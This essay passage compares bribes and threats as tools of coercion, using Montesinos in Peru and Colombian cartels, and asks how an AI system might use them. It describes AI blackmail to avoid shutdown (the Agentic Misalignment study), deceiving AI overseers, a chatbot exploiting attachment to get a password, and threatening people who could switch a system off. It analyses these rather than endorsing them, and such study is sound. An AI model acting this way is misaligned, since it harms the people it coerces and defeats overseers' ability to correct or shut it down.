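Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori, could use either bribes or threats, and mostly used bribes. He kept receipts and filmed many of his meetings, so McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, had an unusually detailed record of the prices he paid. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000, when he was trying to get Fujimori elected for a third term.

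| Whom Montesinos bribed | Typical monthly payment to each | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges, a rough guess |
| The largest television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million |

The whole operation cost roughly $3.5 million a month, or about 13 cents for each person in Peru.

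Television owners were richer than judges, but McMillan and Zoido think they could also demand larger bribes because Montesinos needed all of them. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and five others to stay in theirs and inform on their colleagues. If one asked for too much, he could try another of the 69. But a single independent channel with a large audience could expose everything. Similarly, if an AI system seeking help from inside a company could use any one of 300 employees, it could look for one who would accept a small bribe. If only one employee knew the password, that employee could demand much more.

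Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief, used threats as a last resort. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of one of the country's largest television channels, said he had turned down $19 million. After his channel reported on abuses by the secret police, the government took away his citizenship, so he could no longer legally own the channel. A friendly judge gave control to other shareholders. This silenced the channel, but it also led to demonstrations in Lima and a resolution of condemnation in the US House of Representatives.

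Montesinos could control people through blackmail as well as bribes. Every film of someone taking cash was also evidence he could use against that person, and he had other people filmed in a brothel so that he could blackmail them. A judge who stayed loyal may have wanted the next payment or may have been afraid of the film.

His control also ended suddenly. In September 2000 a small cable channel that he had not bribed showed one of his films, in which he paid an opposition congressman to change sides. Montesinos ordered the other channels to play the story down and warned their owners that they would fall with him. They broadcast the film anyway, and the government collapsed. The people he bribed had obeyed him only as long as they thought he would stay in power.

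### Bribes backed by threats

Drug traffickers in Colombia used to offer officials "plata o plomo" (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. In the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, bribes and threats work better together than separately.

Suppose an official would need $10,000 to make up for the guilt and risk of doing a gang a favour. If the gang also threatens him with harm that he would pay $4,000 to avoid, he will accept $6,000. The gang saves $4,000 and has to hurt only the officials who refuse. Some favours that were too expensive at $10,000 are worth buying at $6,000, so corruption becomes more common. The threats also make public office less attractive to able people.

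In this model, the gang uses more of whichever becomes cheaper, threats or bribes, and less of the other. So a machine that made incentives cheaper would rely less on threats only if it made threats cheaper by a smaller amount, or not at all. Even then it would still make some threats. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the first small bribe and the first small threat cost almost nothing, so an active gang always uses both.

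This seems to contradict Baliga and Ely, who argue that being able to threaten someone ruins the option of paying them. The results differ because the gang wants one known favour, while Ben wants an unknown number of secrets, so buying one sets off the ratchet effect. Dal Bó and colleagues also assume that the official believes the threat, which is reasonable for a cartel that has killed judges but less so for a new gang.

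Criminals seem to switch between bribes and threats. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) finds that better-paid politicians are more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and that criminal groups respond with violence. Criminals may therefore threaten the politicians they can't bribe.

One striking success for threats came in June 2002, when the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, told 463 mayors to resign or face kidnapping or murder. Two months later, it had killed two mayors and 222 had resigned. Some might have resigned anyway, but the threat probably caused most of the resignations, and bribing 222 mayors to give up their careers would have cost far more than threatening them.

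Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010), in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*, explain why threats can be so cheap. If someone gives in to a threat, the punishment is not used and can back another threat, whereas a reward is gone once it is paid. To get $100 worth of effort from each of 100 people, one after another, an employer needs $10,000 in rewards but perhaps only one punishment. The FARC's demand that mayors resign also suited threats, because every mayor could comply and anyone could see who had.

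### What a machine could pay for, and what it could change

A system that changes people's incentives needs something to offer them, and AI systems can already pay people to do small jobs. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world, opened on February 1, 2026. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, people list their skills and hourly rates, and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to bring more beer when it was running low.

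The number of advertisements is a poor measure of how much work people did. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried to find work on the site and earned nothing. The company's profile at Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, mentions some real projects, including a laundromat managed by an AI. So a machine can already hire a stranger for an errand. To buy a serious betrayal, it would need far more money and a target willing to take it. Montesinos spent public funds, but an AI system without an income would first have to earn, steal or borrow the money.

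A system that changes people's values doesn't need money, but the change has to last. In the British trials, most of the effect of an AI's arguments faded within months. Having to keep coming back would be a serious problem for a human recruiter, but a chatbot can easily repeat a conversation as long as the person keeps talking to it.

Emotional attachment could keep people talking to a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end, although people who were already becoming lonely may have chosen to use it more. In August 2025, OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it released a successor. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model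 for paying subscribers.

People will therefore go to some trouble to keep a chatbot they like, but this is weak evidence that a chatbot could direct them. The protesters were asking for something they already wanted, and Fang and colleagues did not test whether dependent users would make sacrifices at a chatbot's request. Their four-week study was also too short to show what years of daily conversation might do.

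Attachment also blurs the line between changing values and making threats. Suppose Ana has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year, and it says it will stop unless she gives it her employer's password. By the usual test this is a threat, because refusing would leave her worse off than she normally is, but the chatbot also taught her to want what it is threatening to take away.

### When models choose blackmail

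Nobody knows whether a very capable system would choose the most efficient means available. People often don't. The CIA had plenty of money and experienced interviewers, but it still chose harsh interrogation, partly because its officers believed milder methods would be too slow. A machine could similarly misjudge how efficient its options are, or it could have learned to make threats from examples in its training.

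In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 AI models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of the tests, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was being tested.

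The researchers had deliberately left the models with hardly any other way to reach their goals. Anthropic had earlier reported that when Claude Opus 4 had more options, it strongly preferred acceptable ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. This somewhat supports the idea that a system with better means would use fewer threats. A more direct test would have been to give the models a budget and let them choose between bribing the executive and blackmailing him, but nobody did this.

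These models are old now, but training a model to behave well still doesn't reliably remove the problem. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three copies of a small open model, each to follow a different version of a set of written rules that included avoiding harm. On a test based on Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, two of the copies took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often.

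Because the executive in the blackmail tests was fictional, the tests measure what models choose to do but not whether people give in. A real executive might have confessed to his wife, called the IT department, or doubted that the system could carry out its threat after being shut down.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that telling an AI agent to deceive an AI overseer raised the overseer's approval rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. An AI overseer has no family or career to protect, so people could easily respond to threats differently.

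### Where a threat may still be cheaper

The strongest reply to the substitution argument is that automation also makes threats easier to make, as it already has for extortionists. If the effort needed to make a threat falls as fast as the effort needed to hold a conversation, the comparison between them may not change much. Threats may even gain more than payments do, because a payment still has to be worth something to the person who receives it, even if a machine makes it easier to offer.

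Threats probably still work better than persuasion or incentives when a coercer wants one visible act that the target can certainly do, such as transferring money or resigning from a job. They may also be the only means left when the target won't take money or be persuaded, as with Ivcher, or when the coercer has nothing to offer. They are a poor way to get a long, honest account of what someone knows, or years of willing help, and money or a shared cause has a better record for both.

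A threat can also be much cheaper when the aim is to stop people from doing something. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci note that governments punish thieves rather than reward everyone who doesn't steal. Suppose 1,000 people each have the power to switch off an AI system. Paying each of them $10,000 not to would cost $10 million. If the system instead threatened to ruin the first person who tried, the threat would cost nothing as long as everyone believed it. But it would also give all 1,000 people a new reason to want the system switched off, and if they acted together, a system that could ruin only one of them would have no defence.
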